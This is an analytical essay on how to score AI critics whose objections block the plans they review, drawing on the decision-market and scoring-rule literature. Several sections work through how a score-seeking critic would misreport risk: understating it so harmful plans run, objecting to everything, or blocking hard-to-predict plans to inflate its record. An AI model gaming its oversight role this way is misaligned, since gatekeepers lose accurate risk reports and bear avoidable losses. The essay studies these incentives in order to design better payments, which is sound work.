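# Scoring AI critics whose objections stop the plans they warn about

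## Why does a heeded warning leave nothing to score?

An AI critic is a system that reviews a plan before anyone carries it out and estimates the probability, p, that the plan will do harm. The plan may come from a person or from another AI system, such as an agent that proposes a change to a company's payment software. A gatekeeper then decides whether the plan goes ahead. The gatekeeper can be a human manager or a few lines of code that compare p with a fixed limit. It runs the plan if p is low enough and blocks it otherwise. A plan whose p is above the limit is called a flagged plan.

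*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a research plan for an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, and that could act as a critic of other systems. It would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action violates some plausible reading of a safety specification, and an estimate above a threshold would lead to rejection. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, includes a simpler, working critic. This guardrail model reads the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the agent's next action, then classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Only allowed actions execute. If an action is blocked, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes something else from the same state.

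When an agent drops an action because a guardrail flagged it as unsafe, the action never has an outcome, so nobody finds out whether it was unsafe.

### Four cases, three kinds of record

Some numbers help. Suppose a plan that works gains the gatekeeper $10,000, a harmful plan loses $40,000, and a blocked plan neither earns nor costs anything. If the gatekeeper takes the critic's p at face value, running the plan is worth on average

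(1 − p) × 10,000 − p × 40,000 = 10,000 − 50,000p dollars.

That is zero at p = 0.2, positive below it and negative above it, so the gatekeeper runs plans with a reported harm probability of 0.2 or less and blocks the rest. (At exactly 0.2, blocking would be equally good.) In general, the limit is gain / (gain + loss). If the possible loss were $990,000 and the gain stayed the same, the limit would drop to 1%.

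A plan is either harmful or harmless, and the gatekeeper either runs it or blocks it:

| | Gatekeeper runs the plan (p ≤ 0.2) | Gatekeeper blocks the plan (p > 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan would do harm** | Missed harm. The $40,000 loss is there to see. | Correct warning. The gatekeeper avoids a $40,000 loss and sees nothing. |
| **The plan would do no harm** | Correct clearance. The $10,000 gain is there to see. | False alarm. The gatekeeper forgoes a $10,000 gain and sees nothing. |

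The two cases on the left leave different records, but the two on the right leave the same one: a plan, a number above 0.2, and an unchanged bank balance.

This matters more over many plans than over one. Suppose the critic gives each of a hundred plans a 0.3 probability of doing harm, and the gatekeeper blocks them all. If 0.3 is right, about thirty would have done harm and seventy would have worked, so blocking them avoids $1.2 million of losses and gives up $700,000 of gains, leaving the gatekeeper $500,000 better off. Now suppose the critic greatly overestimates the risk, and only five would have done harm. Blocking all hundred then avoids $200,000 of losses and gives up $950,000 of gains, leaving the gatekeeper $750,000 worse off. The records are identical in both cases, with a hundred plans flagged at 0.3 and blocked.

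When a critic underestimates risk, the outcomes of the plans it passes can reveal the error. If it passes a hundred plans, giving each a 0.05 probability of harm, and twenty do harm, the gatekeeper can compare those twenty with the expected five. Ordinary experience therefore corrects a critic that is too permissive but not one that is too cautious.

Statisticians call this pattern of missing data selective labels, and it is much older than AI critics. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes it in lending, where the lender learns whether a borrower repays or defaults only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail, where courts use risk tools to predict whether a defendant will miss the trial date or commit another crime. A detained defendant can do neither, so judges' earlier decisions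 censor the outcomes the tools are meant to predict.

Learning theorists study a simpler version of this problem called apple tasting. A learner classifies apples as good or bad and finds out the truth only about the ones it eats. In the formal set-up of *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), an apple the learner declines goes into its history with a star in place of its label. Refusing a good apple still adds one to the learner's error count, but the learner can't see the count. A false alarm likewise loses the $10,000, whether or not anyone finds out.

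A gatekeeper who judges or retrains the critic only on the plans that ran can be badly misled. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct a small example. In loan terms, nine applicants in ten are of one type, the tenth is of another, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number. At zero it accepts everybody, and at any positive setting it accepts only the rarer type. A lender who could see all the outcomes would choose zero. But a lender who starts from a positive setting and retrains only on accepted loans sees the rarer type repay every time and raises the number to its maximum, which further lowers the model's estimate for the rejected nine-tenths. The example shows that a model can get good results on accepted cases while being wrong about nearly all the others. It is a worst case by design, because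 the model has no setting that means "everyone repays", so it doesn't indicate how often real systems drift like this.

### Scoring a forecast when the outcome always arrives

A lender with selective labels is trying to learn from its own data. The gatekeeper has a further problem because it gets its probability from a separate party, which may not report what it believes. The standard way to get honest probabilities from a forecaster is a scoring rule, a formula that rewards the forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. The reward can be money, reputation or, for an AI system, the reward used in training.

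Scoring rules began in weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier in 1950 with the first attempt at a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. A rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. Strict propriety matters because a rule that is only proper may give forecasters no reason to be accurate. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of paying every forecaster a flat $5, which is proper because no lie earns more than the truth.

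Brier's rule, in the form used here, is the quadratic score:

S = 1 − (o − p)²

Here p is the reported harm probability, and o is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A report of 0 scores 1, the maximum, if no harm follows and 0 if harm does. Much of the literature drops the "1 −" and treats (o − p)² as a penalty to minimize, while *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) uses the form above, where higher is better. Chen and colleagues use a version that, for two outcomes, equals 2S − 1. These differences don't matter here, because multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a constant doesn't change which report is best.

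Take a critic that believes a plan has a 0.3 chance of doing harm, and suppose for now that the plan will run whatever the critic reports. If it reports 0.3, it scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when harm occurs and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when it doesn't. By its own lights the first happens 30% of the time, so it expects 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79. The same sum for some other reports:

| Reported p | Score if harm occurs | Score if no harm occurs | Expected score at a belief of 0.3 |
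|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| **0.3** | **0.51** | **0.91** | **0.79** |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

Honesty wins, and not because 0.3 is a lucky choice. Write q for the critic's belief. A little algebra turns the expected score into

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The critic cannot control the first two terms. The third is a penalty equal to the squared difference between report and belief, which the critic avoids only by reporting p = q.

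A small lie lowers the critic's expected score only slightly. Shading 0.3 down to 0.2 lowers it by 0.01, yet that shift decides whether this gatekeeper blocks the plan or lets it run. Strict properness guarantees that honesty gets the best expected score, but not that it does so by a large margin.

### What the veto changes

The calculation above assumed that the plan would run whatever the critic reported, so for every p in the table it weighted one score for harm and one for no harm. That assumption holds in weather forecasting, where a forecast of rain doesn't stop anyone from observing the next day's weather. It fails when the critic's warning can veto the plan. If the plan runs only when the critic reports 0.2 or less, any higher report leaves no outcome o to put into the formula. The honest report of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.79, but it stops the plan, so nobody can tell whether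 it should score 0.51 for harm or 0.91 for no harm.

The gatekeeper can still pay the critic something for a blocked plan. It can pay zero, or a fixed fee, or cancel the prediction and pretend that nobody made it. But it can't make the payment depend on whether the warning was right, because it doesn't know. The critic's single number therefore does two jobs. It is a forecast, and it also settles whether anyone will check the forecast, which gives a critic that cares about its score room to misreport. (Running a few flagged plans at random is the best-known way to close the gap.)

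Chen and colleagues describe the problem more generally. A decision maker choosing among several actions wants a conditional prediction for each, meaning the probability of an outcome if that action is taken, rather than a single forecast of the future. In their example, a company is deciding between solar and wind energy, and an expert gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The company picks one, sees how it turns out, and never learns how the other would have done. Chen and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary forecasting because the experts can affect which possible future gets observed.

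The critic's case is the simplest possible, with only two actions, run and block. In the running example, the result of blocking is known, so the critic makes only one conditional prediction, the probability of harm if the plan runs. Whenever that probability is high enough to justify blocking the plan, blocking it removes the evidence needed to score the prediction.

A critic is there to influence the decision, so a heeded warning doesn't show that it has too much influence. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a paper on paying AI systems for advice, distinguishes two effects of an adviser's report. The report can influence the decision, which the designer wants, and it can influence the label that determines the adviser's pay, which the designer should fear. Della Penna's main worry about the second effect is that an adviser will steer the label. A critic with a veto has cruder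 control, since it can prevent a label from being produced but can't choose what the label will be. Under a threshold rule, the designer can't remove that control without also removing the critic's influence over the decision.

### A heeded warning is not a self-defeating forecast

This puzzle sounds like an older one. In a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named the opposite type the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true, but he then set it aside. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, calls it the mirror image of the better-known kind and remarks that it has attracted little attention. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use the standard modern example, in which a traffic app predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up.

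A self-defeating forecast is false. If a traffic app predicts a clear road and so many drivers take it that it jams, anyone stuck there can confirm that the app was wrong. A critic warns that a plan would do harm if it ran, and blocking the plan doesn't make that false. If new payment software would have charged customers twice, that remains true when the software is never used, but nobody can observe the double charges.

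In the example, the critic can give a correct number only because the prediction is conditional on the plan running. Suppose the gatekeeper instead asks for the unconditional probability that harm will occur, and the true chance of harm from running the plan is 0.3. A report of 0.2 or less lets the plan run, and harm follows 30% of the time, so the report was too low. A report above 0.2 stops the plan and harm never follows, so the report was too high. No report is correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a result from the 1950s, due to Grunberg and Modigliani and to Simon, that there is always some public forecast that will come true if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. That condition fails here because the chance of harm drops from 0.3 to zero as the report passes 0.2. The correct conditional prediction is 0.3 whether the plan runs or is stopped.

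A conditional question therefore keeps the warning meaningful, and designers of AI critics have good reason to ask one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* goes further and suggests asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's answer has no influence on the world, so that the AI can't choose among self-fulfilling predictions. But when a plan is blocked, nobody can observe what would have happened if no one had acted on the answer.

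The separation is a little less clean in practice than in the example, because a warning can change how a plan is run without stopping it. A gatekeeper given a probability of 0.15 may run the payment change but assign an engineer to watch it, and the engineer may catch the double charge in time. The critic then looks too pessimistic. The gatekeeper can easily fix this by asking for the probability of harm if the plan runs with an engineer watching, then comparing the answer with what happens. At 0.3 the gatekeeper stops the plan, so it has no outcome to compare with the answer, however it words the question.

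## What does a critic gain by misreporting when blocked plans go unscored?

The simplest way to handle a forecast about an action nobody took is to cancel it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in 1999 for decision markets, in which people bet on what would follow from each possible action and a decision maker uses the prices to choose one. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he dates the underlying idea to a post from April 1996. His early proposal *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* describes a separate market in a company's shares in which all trades are canceled unless the chief executive steps down within a year. Buyers pay only if the executive steps down in that time, so the price should reflect what traders think the shares would be worth in that case.

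When a gatekeeper blocks a plan, it can void the critic's estimate, leaving it unscored because the plan never ran.

Leaving cancelled plans unscored can reward misreporting only when the critic's forecast influences whether a plan runs. Suppose a coin toss settles whether each plan runs. The critic's report is then scored only when the plan runs, and in those cases honesty gets the best expected score, just as it would if every plan ran. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, note that ordinary scoring rules still work for forecasts that depend on a random event.

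### A lie about wind energy

Chen and colleagues show this with their example of a company choosing between solar and wind. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The one expert who has yet to trade agrees with the market about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. After this expert reports, the company will invest in whichever looks more likely to make a profit.

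The market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The payment is the new forecast's score minus the previous one's. The market cancels all payments for the action the company doesn't choose.

If the expert is honest, it lowers the solar forecast to one third and leaves wind alone. Wind now looks better, so the company chooses it. The expert earns nothing for wind, because it didn't change that forecast, and nothing for solar, because the market cancelled it. As with a heeded warning, the correction saved the company from a worse investment, but because the company acted on it, the company never found out whether the correction was right.

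The expert can do better by also claiming that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then chooses solar, the false claim about wind goes unscored, and the correction to solar counts. On the quadratic score that Chen and colleagues use, the correction gains two thirds of a point if solar loses money and costs two thirds of a point if it makes a profit. The expert thinks a loss is twice as likely as a profit, so it expects

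2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.

| | Solar forecast | Wind forecast | Company chooses | Expert's expected pay | Chance of profit, in the expert's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest report** | 1/3 | 2/5 | Wind | 0 | 2/5 |
| **False report** | 1/3 | 0 | Solar | 2/9 | 1/3 |

The lie doesn't even have to be that big, since any wind forecast below one third would have the same effect.

An expert with good news about an option can also gain by misreporting. In an example from Teschner and colleagues, a manager is choosing between two developers, and the market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert thinks A's figure should be 70% and B's is right. The manager should hire B either way, so the expert earns nothing by honestly correcting A's price. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert profits from the correction.

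The expert in these examples doesn't care which energy source or developer wins. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that in Othman and Sandholm's original result, even a neutral trader can gain by causing a worse choice, and it still describes basing real decisions on such markets as a hard problem. Screening advisers for conflicts of interest would not help, because the payment scheme itself creates the conflict.

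### Preferring the predictable action

An adviser can have a reason to lie even when there is no earlier forecast to correct. Othman and Sandholm first formalized this single-adviser problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Suppose an adviser thinks one action has a one-half chance of success and another a one-quarter chance. The decision maker takes the action with the higher reported chance, then gives the adviser a score of 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened.

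An honest adviser sends the decision maker to the first action and scores 1 + log₁₀(0.5), or about 0.7, whether it succeeds or fails. A dishonest adviser says the first action has almost no chance, so the decision maker takes the second. The adviser's forecast for that action is an honest 0.25, which scores 0.398 if it succeeds and 0.875 if it fails. The adviser expects

0.25 × 0.398 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.756.

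Misreporting raises the critic's score because the second action is easier to predict. Under both logarithmic and quadratic scoring, an honest forecaster scores higher on average when its probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is near one half. That is reasonable when the forecaster can't choose the question. Here the critic can choose it by misreporting, and it scores better on an action that will probably fail than on one that is equally likely to succeed or fail.

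### The fee for a blocked plan

A critic with a veto can't use this exact trick, because it makes only one conditional prediction and has no second action to lie about. It chooses between having its forecast scored and receiving whatever reward the gatekeeper gives for a blocked plan. The size of that reward determines the direction in which the critic misreports its forecast.

Take the earlier gatekeeper, with its limit of 0.2, its $10,000 gain from a plan that works and its $40,000 loss from a harmful one. It scores plans that run with S = 1 − (o − p)² and pays nothing for blocked ones. The critic believes that a plan has a 0.6 chance of doing harm. If it reports 0.6, the gatekeeper blocks the plan and the critic earns 0. If it reports 0.2, the plan runs and the critic expects

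1 − 0.6 × 0.4 − (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.60.

A report below 0.2 would also let the plan run, but it would score less because it would be further from the critic's belief. So the critic reports exactly 0.2, and the gatekeeper runs a plan that loses $20,000 on average. Under this scheme the critic never objects. Even if it were certain that a plan would do harm, it would score 0.36 by reporting 0.2 and nothing by objecting.

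Now suppose the gatekeeper records the score as a penalty, −(o − p)², and still gives 0 for a blocked plan. A critic that believes a plan has a 0.1 chance of doing harm expects −0.09 from an honest report, because the plan runs and a forecast of 0.1 is penalized whether or not harm occurs. If the critic objects, it gets 0, the best possible score. The same is true of every plan whose outcome is uncertain, so the critic objects to all of them. Each time the critic blocks a plan like this one, the gatekeeper gives up an average gain of $5,000.

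The two formulas differ only by the constant 1. This constant doesn't affect which report is best when every forecast is scored, but it does when the critic can veto plans, because the critic then receives it only if the plan runs. The constant rewards the critic for letting plans through, and removing it leaves only penalties for doing so.

Other fees give results between these extremes. The table uses S for plans that run:

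| Fee for a blocked plan | What the critic does | The gatekeeper's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never objects, and reports 0.2 for every plan it thinks is riskier than that | Runs every bad plan |
| 0.5 | Objects only if it believes the harm probability is above about 0.77 | Runs plans with a risk between 0.2 and 0.77 |
| 0.9 | Objects if it believes the harm probability is above about 0.11 | Blocks plans with a risk between 0.11 and 0.2 |
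| 1 | Objects unless it is certain that the plan is harmless | Blocks nearly every good plan |

A fee between 0.5 and 0.9 would make this gatekeeper's decisions correct, but it wouldn't make the critic report its number honestly for the plans it stops.

A designer can introduce the penalty scheme without noticing, because it can look like neutral record-keeping. If the designer logs a squared error for every plan that runs and nothing for the rest, a critic that aims to keep its total error low does best by objecting to every plan.

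If the gatekeeper judges the critic by its average score over only the plans that ran, the critic can also improve its record by blocking plans that are hard to predict. For example, the critic might review ten plans, one with a 0.01 chance of harm and nine with a 0.1 chance. If it is honest about all ten, they all run and its expected average is about 0.92. If it lets only the safest one run, its expected average is about 0.99. Adding a constant to the score doesn't help, since it raises both averages equally.

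Rewarding a critic for improving on an earlier estimate, as in the solar example, can instead encourage warnings too weak to stop the plan. Suppose an earlier reviewer put the risk at 0.05 and the critic believes it is 0.6. An honest report blocks the plan and earns 0. A report of 0.2 improves the estimate but lets the plan run, and the critic expects to gain 0.55² − 0.4², or about 0.14. The critic can't expect to gain from a false objection under this scheme, because an honest forecast that lets the plan run has an expected score of at least 0.

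As with honest mistakes, outcomes can reveal when a critic understates risk but not when it overstates it. A critic that objects to a hundred plans, each with a 0.1 chance of harm, costs the gatekeeper $500,000 in expected gains and has no errors on its record.

### Do people actually lie when it pays?

All these calculations assume that the forecaster finds and submits the most profitable report. Teschner and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether people do this, using workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

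Each participant saw two urns of 100 balls, and each urn held either 32 or 68 black ones. An automated decision maker was programmed to try to draw a black ball, but it had no information about the urns' contents. The participant knew the contents and traded in two markets, one per urn, whose final prices served as forecasts of drawing black. Everyone played eight rounds. Only some starting prices made it profitable to mislead the decision maker.

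The researchers made lying as easy as they could. They told participants exactly how many black balls each urn contained and displayed the expected payout in each market. They also excluded anyone who didn't get a perfect score on a test of the rules, which removed nearly half the applicants. When lying was more profitable than honesty, it earned about five times as much on average. But the sums were small, with participants in the first experiment receiving an average of $2.49 for about fifteen minutes' work.

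In that experiment, each participant traded alone under one of four rules for drawing a ball. The decision maker drew from both urns, picked one at random, always picked the urn with the higher price, or picked with probabilities that favoured the higher price. Under the last three rules, it cancelled the market for the urn it didn't pick.

| How the decision maker drew | Participants | Higher price on the wrong urn | Wrong urn actually chosen |
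|---|---|---|---|
| From both urns | 67 | 17.4% | No choice to make |
| From one at random | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Probably from the higher-priced urn | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always from the higher-priced urn | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Participants did manipulate prices. In rounds where lying could be profitable, the combined pricing error across the two markets was about 33 points when the decision maker drew from both urns, and nearly 6 points higher under either rule that used the prices. In rounds where lying couldn't be profitable, the rules made no significant difference. Confusion about the rules would have raised errors in both kinds of round, so the difference points to deliberate manipulation. Participants also earned more on average under the two price-based rules.

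However, manipulation raised the share of misleading prices by only about three or four percentage points, a surprisingly weak response to a fivefold return. Most of the error was there even when nobody had a reason to lie. Teschner and colleagues suggest that people have a deeply ingrained habit of moving a price towards what they believe, and say they too felt tempted to trade honestly in trial runs of the experiment.

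In theory, picking an urn partly at random should have reduced manipulation. It didn't, and it led to far more wrong choices (40.2% against 21.8%). Teschner and colleagues conclude that a decision maker would do better to follow the prices. That is fair for the rule they tested, but the rule was very random. It did about as badly as a decision maker who follows the higher price only two times in three. The payments they describe also aren't weighted by the chance of selection, which is how the theory removes the incentive to lie. We can therefore infer little from this result about a gatekeeper that runs only one flagged plan in a hundred.

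### Adding a second trader

For the second experiment, Teschner and colleagues put participants in pairs, with 92 people under the random rule and 94 under the rule that always followed the higher price. Lying was now risky because if one trader pushed down the price of the better urn, the other could push it back up and profit from the correction. But a trader could still manipulate the price in the last seconds before the market closed.

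This time the researchers found no sign of manipulation. In rounds where traders could gain by lying, the pricing error was 0.6 points lower under the price-based rule than under the random one. The researchers conclude that a second trader eliminates the problem, but they have too little data to show that. The estimate rests on 283 pairs of markets, compared with 1,548 in the first experiment, and its standard error is about 5 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points lower to 9 points higher, a range that easily includes the 6 points found when people traded alone.

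*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) tested how well traders in ordinary prediction markets correct a distorted price. Researchers placed bets in 817 markets, choosing at random how to intervene in each. Later traders moved prices only part of the way back to where they had been, and markets with more traders were harder to move. In a further set of markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, prices stayed higher where the researchers had bet "yes" than where they had bet "no". The study didn't involve cancelled bets, so it doesn't show whether voiding bets tempts traders to distort prices.

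The chance to trade last also matters. Teschner and colleagues mention the American Civics Exchange, a site that awarded monthly prizes based on prices at a fixed time. In its first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The site then switched to a random, unannounced closing time. A lone critic who reports directly to the gatekeeper is always in the position of those late traders, because nobody else can respond before the gatekeeper reads the report.

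### Later experiments

ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, ran a laboratory experiment with 96 people in Auckland. Nobody knew what was in the two urns, but each participant saw one ball from one of them. Groups of four then traded on whether each urn was mostly red or mostly blue. Some groups traded under a rule that always revealed the urn more likely to be red, according to market prices. For others, that urn had a 75% chance of being revealed and the other had a 25% chance, with a higher payout on the less likely urn to compensate. A third set of groups had both urns revealed.

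ElKashef found that the markets combined people's private information, and that it mattered whether the decision rule gave traders an incentive to be honest. This counts against the idea that a few extra traders make the rule irrelevant. But participants lost what they had spent on the unrevealed urn instead of getting it back, so this isn't a clean test of voiding. By ElKashef's account, however, an earlier thesis by Forsell, from 2016, found no significant difference in accuracy between decision markets whose rule rewarded honesty and those whose rule didn't, and both were less accurate than an ordinary prediction market. ElKashef attributes the poor performance of Forsell's markets to their complexity.

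Decision markets have also guided some real choices. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The organizers then repeated the twelve experiments with the highest prices, the twelve with the lowest and two chosen at random. Of the top twelve, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom twelve. The prices were therefore informative, but traders had less to gain from lying than a critic with a veto does. In *Invitation to Decision Markets*, their call for participants, the organizers promised that every study had some chance of selection. A very pessimistic forecast also guaranteed that a study would be tested, whereas a critic's pessimistic forecast prevents the test.

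Cancelled bets can distort prices even when nobody is trying to mislead. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes an experiment that a user named Bolton Bailey ran on Manifold, a prediction-market website. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B would always land the same way, with a 59% chance that it was always heads. The organizer would reveal coin B's type a day before trading closed, then flip the coin with the higher price and refund all bets on the other. Before the reveal, traders priced B well above A, although they knew A was more likely to land heads. If B turned out to be always tails, its price would collapse and they would get their money back, so a bet on B would count only if it was going to win.

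In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set the prices and before anyone decides. He proposes making the decision straight after the prices are set, or letting people with the decision maker's information trade too. An AI critic faces the same problem if the gatekeeper does its own inspection after hearing the critic. Only plans that pass the inspection get scored, and those are safer than average. To score well, a critic will therefore estimate the risk of plans that pass, which is lower than the risk of the plan in front of it.

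### A lone critic that optimizes hard

The small effects that Teschner and colleagues found give little reassurance about an AI critic. They found clear manipulation when one trader acted alone, knew the answer and faced a decision maker that used the prices. A critic with a veto is in much the same position, except that it usually has to estimate the risk. Uncertainty reduces the gain from lying in the urn experiments, where the liar needs to know which market is worth more, but in the veto examples the critic was unsure about every plan and still gained by misreporting.

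The people in the experiments had fifteen minutes of practice, small sums at stake and a habit of trading honestly. The share of misleading prices rose over the eight rounds when lying could be profitable, but it didn't rise significantly faster under the price-based rules, so it isn't good evidence that people were learning to manipulate. An AI system that adjusts its reports over many thousands of scored plans has far more opportunity to find a lie that raises its score, even without understanding the scheme. If objections keep scoring higher than clearances, a process that reinforces high-scoring reports will produce more objections.

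Whether a particular critic would learn to misreport this way depends on how its designers train it, and these human experiments can't settle that. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated decision markets with software agents that learn from their scores. But it used scoring rules under which honesty is the best strategy, so the simulations don't show what such agents would learn when blocked plans go unscored.

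## What can be elicited if every objection is obeyed?

Voided predictions and badly chosen fees both tempt a critic to misreport, and a better payment can remove only part of that temptation. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that no payment can make a single adviser strictly prefer honesty about every action, but a suitable one can make it honest about the action that the decision maker takes. A gatekeeper that obeys every objection can therefore get the right decision on every plan and an honest number for each plan that runs, but it can't get a reliable number for the plans it blocks.

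### Why no payment makes every number honest

A decision rule is the fixed way a decision maker turns reports into a choice. It is deterministic if the same reports always lead to the same action. Obeying every objection is a deterministic rule, and so is investing in whichever energy source has the higher reported chance of profit.

Suppose the company is choosing between solar and wind. One expert gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. Another agrees about solar but gives wind only a one-fifth chance. Either honest report leads the company to choose solar, and the company can base its payment only on the report and how solar turns out. Because the experts agree about solar, each report has the same expected payment whichever expert submits it. If one report pays more on average, the expert who holds the other belief gains by submitting it. If both pay the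 same, neither expert loses by submitting the other's report. Either way, at least one expert has no strict reason to be honest.

For every deterministic rule that chooses between two or more actions, some pair of different beliefs leads to the same action and gives that action the same chance of success. To see why with two actions, suppose each one's chance is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, which makes nine possible beliefs. If there were no such pair, the rule could choose each action for at most three beliefs, one for each chance that action might have. That accounts for only six of the nine. So at least two beliefs must lead to the same action and differ only in the other action's chance, and the argument about the two experts applies to them. With more actions, the shortfall is larger.

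A little randomness doesn't necessarily help. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extend the result to many rules that choose at random but sometimes leave an action out. For example, a company with three options might discard the one that looks worst and toss a coin between the others. Two experts who disagree only about how bad the worst option is will produce the same coin toss, so the company can't give both a strict reason to be honest. (Rules that always give every action some chance escape this problem.)

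Suppose one critic believes a plan has a 0.3 chance of doing harm, another believes 0.9, and either number is high enough to veto the plan. If a critic reports honestly, the plan is blocked, and the gatekeeper can base the score only on the number reported. If higher numbers scored better, the first critic would overstate the risk, and if lower numbers scored better, the second would understate it. To avoid tempting either critic, the gatekeeper must give the same score for every number above the veto limit.

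### Honesty about the action taken

Othman and Sandholm therefore proposed a weaker standard, which they called quasi-strict properness. Under a scoring rule that meets it, honesty is strictly best for the action taken, and lying about the other actions gains nothing.

Chen and Kash had to adjust the definition to deal with ties, so they require honesty only about the action the report leads to. Suppose an adviser thinks two actions each have a 0.5 chance of success but reports 0.4 for one of them. The decision maker takes the other action, and the adviser's expected score is the same as if it had reported both chances honestly. Under the original wording, this harmless lie would have counted against Othman and Sandholm's own scoring rule.

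Many familiar scoring rules fail even this weaker standard when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are symmetric, so a forecast of 0.9 earns as much when an action succeeds as a forecast of 0.1 earns when it fails. Under any symmetric rule, a forecast of 0.5 earns a fixed amount, k, whether the action succeeds or fails. An adviser who thinks an action has a 0.1 chance of success can guarantee k by reporting 0.5, so if the rule makes honesty strictly best, an honest report of 0.1 must earn more than k on average. The adviser therefore expects to earn more from this action than from one with a 0.5 chance of success, and gains by steering the decision maker to the worse action.

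Othman and Sandholm's solution was to score success and failure differently. If r is the reported chance that the chosen action will succeed, the adviser scores

1 − (1 − r)² if it succeeds, and −r² if it fails.

An adviser that believes an action's chance of success is b expects a score of b² − (r − b)² if it reports r. Reporting r = b maximizes the expected score, at b². An honest adviser now expects 0.25 from an action with a 0.5 chance of success and 0.01 from one with a 0.1 chance, so it has an incentive to get the decision maker to take the action most likely to succeed.

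### A fixed fee for blocked plans

The gatekeeper can get a similar guarantee by paying a fixed sum, c, for every blocked plan. The right sum is the score that an honest critic would expect from a plan exactly at the limit. For the gatekeeper with a limit of 0.2, the quadratic score gives

c = 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84.

A critic that believes a plan has a 0.1 chance of doing harm expects a score of 0.91 if it reports that chance and the plan runs. It would score 0.84 for a false objection, so it reports honestly. A critic that believes the chance is 0.6 also scores 0.84 for objecting. It could expect only 0.60 from understating the risk to get the plan through, so it objects. For plans that run, the quadratic score still gives the critic its highest expected score for reporting the exact probability it believes.

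This method fails when the limit is above one half. Suppose a successful plan gains $70,000 and a harmful one loses $30,000, so the gatekeeper should run any plan whose probability of harm is 0.7 or less. A critic that honestly reports 0.7 expects a score of 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79, so the fee is set at 0.79. But a critic that believes the probability of harm is 0.5 expects only 0.75 from an honest report, so it objects, and the gatekeeper gives up a plan worth $20,000 on average.

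The critic also makes the opposite mistake. If it believes the chance of harm is 0.8, it can report 0.7, let the plan run and expect a score of 0.83, which is more than the fee. This critic blocks plans with a risk between 0.3 and 0.7 and lets all the others through. No other fee would work, because any fee above 0.75 makes the critic block plans with an even chance of harm, and any fee below 0.91 makes it pass plans that it is certain will do harm.

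The problem is that the critic can get a higher quadratic score when the plan does harm. A report of 0.7 scores 0.91 if the plan does harm and 0.51 if it doesn't. This doesn't happen when the limit is below one half, because every report that lets a plan run then scores higher if no harm follows.

Othman and Sandholm's rule fixes this by deducting one point from the quadratic score whenever harm occurs. A critic that reports harm probability p scores 1 − p² if no harm occurs and −(1 − p)² if harm does. The deduction doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still best for any plan that runs, but the critic can no longer score higher when harm occurs than when the plan succeeds. An honest critic that believes the harm probability is q expects a score of (1 − q)². At the limit of 0.7, the fee is therefore 0.3², or 0.09.

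| Critic's belief | Quadratic score: the most it can expect if the plan runs | With a fee of 0.79 | Asymmetric score: the most it can expect if the plan runs | With a fee of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.84 | Plan runs | 0.64 | Plan runs |
| **0.5** | 0.75 | Critic wrongly objects | 0.25 | Plan runs |
| **0.8** | 0.83 | Critic wrongly lets it run | 0.03 | Critic objects |

### Where the fee comes from

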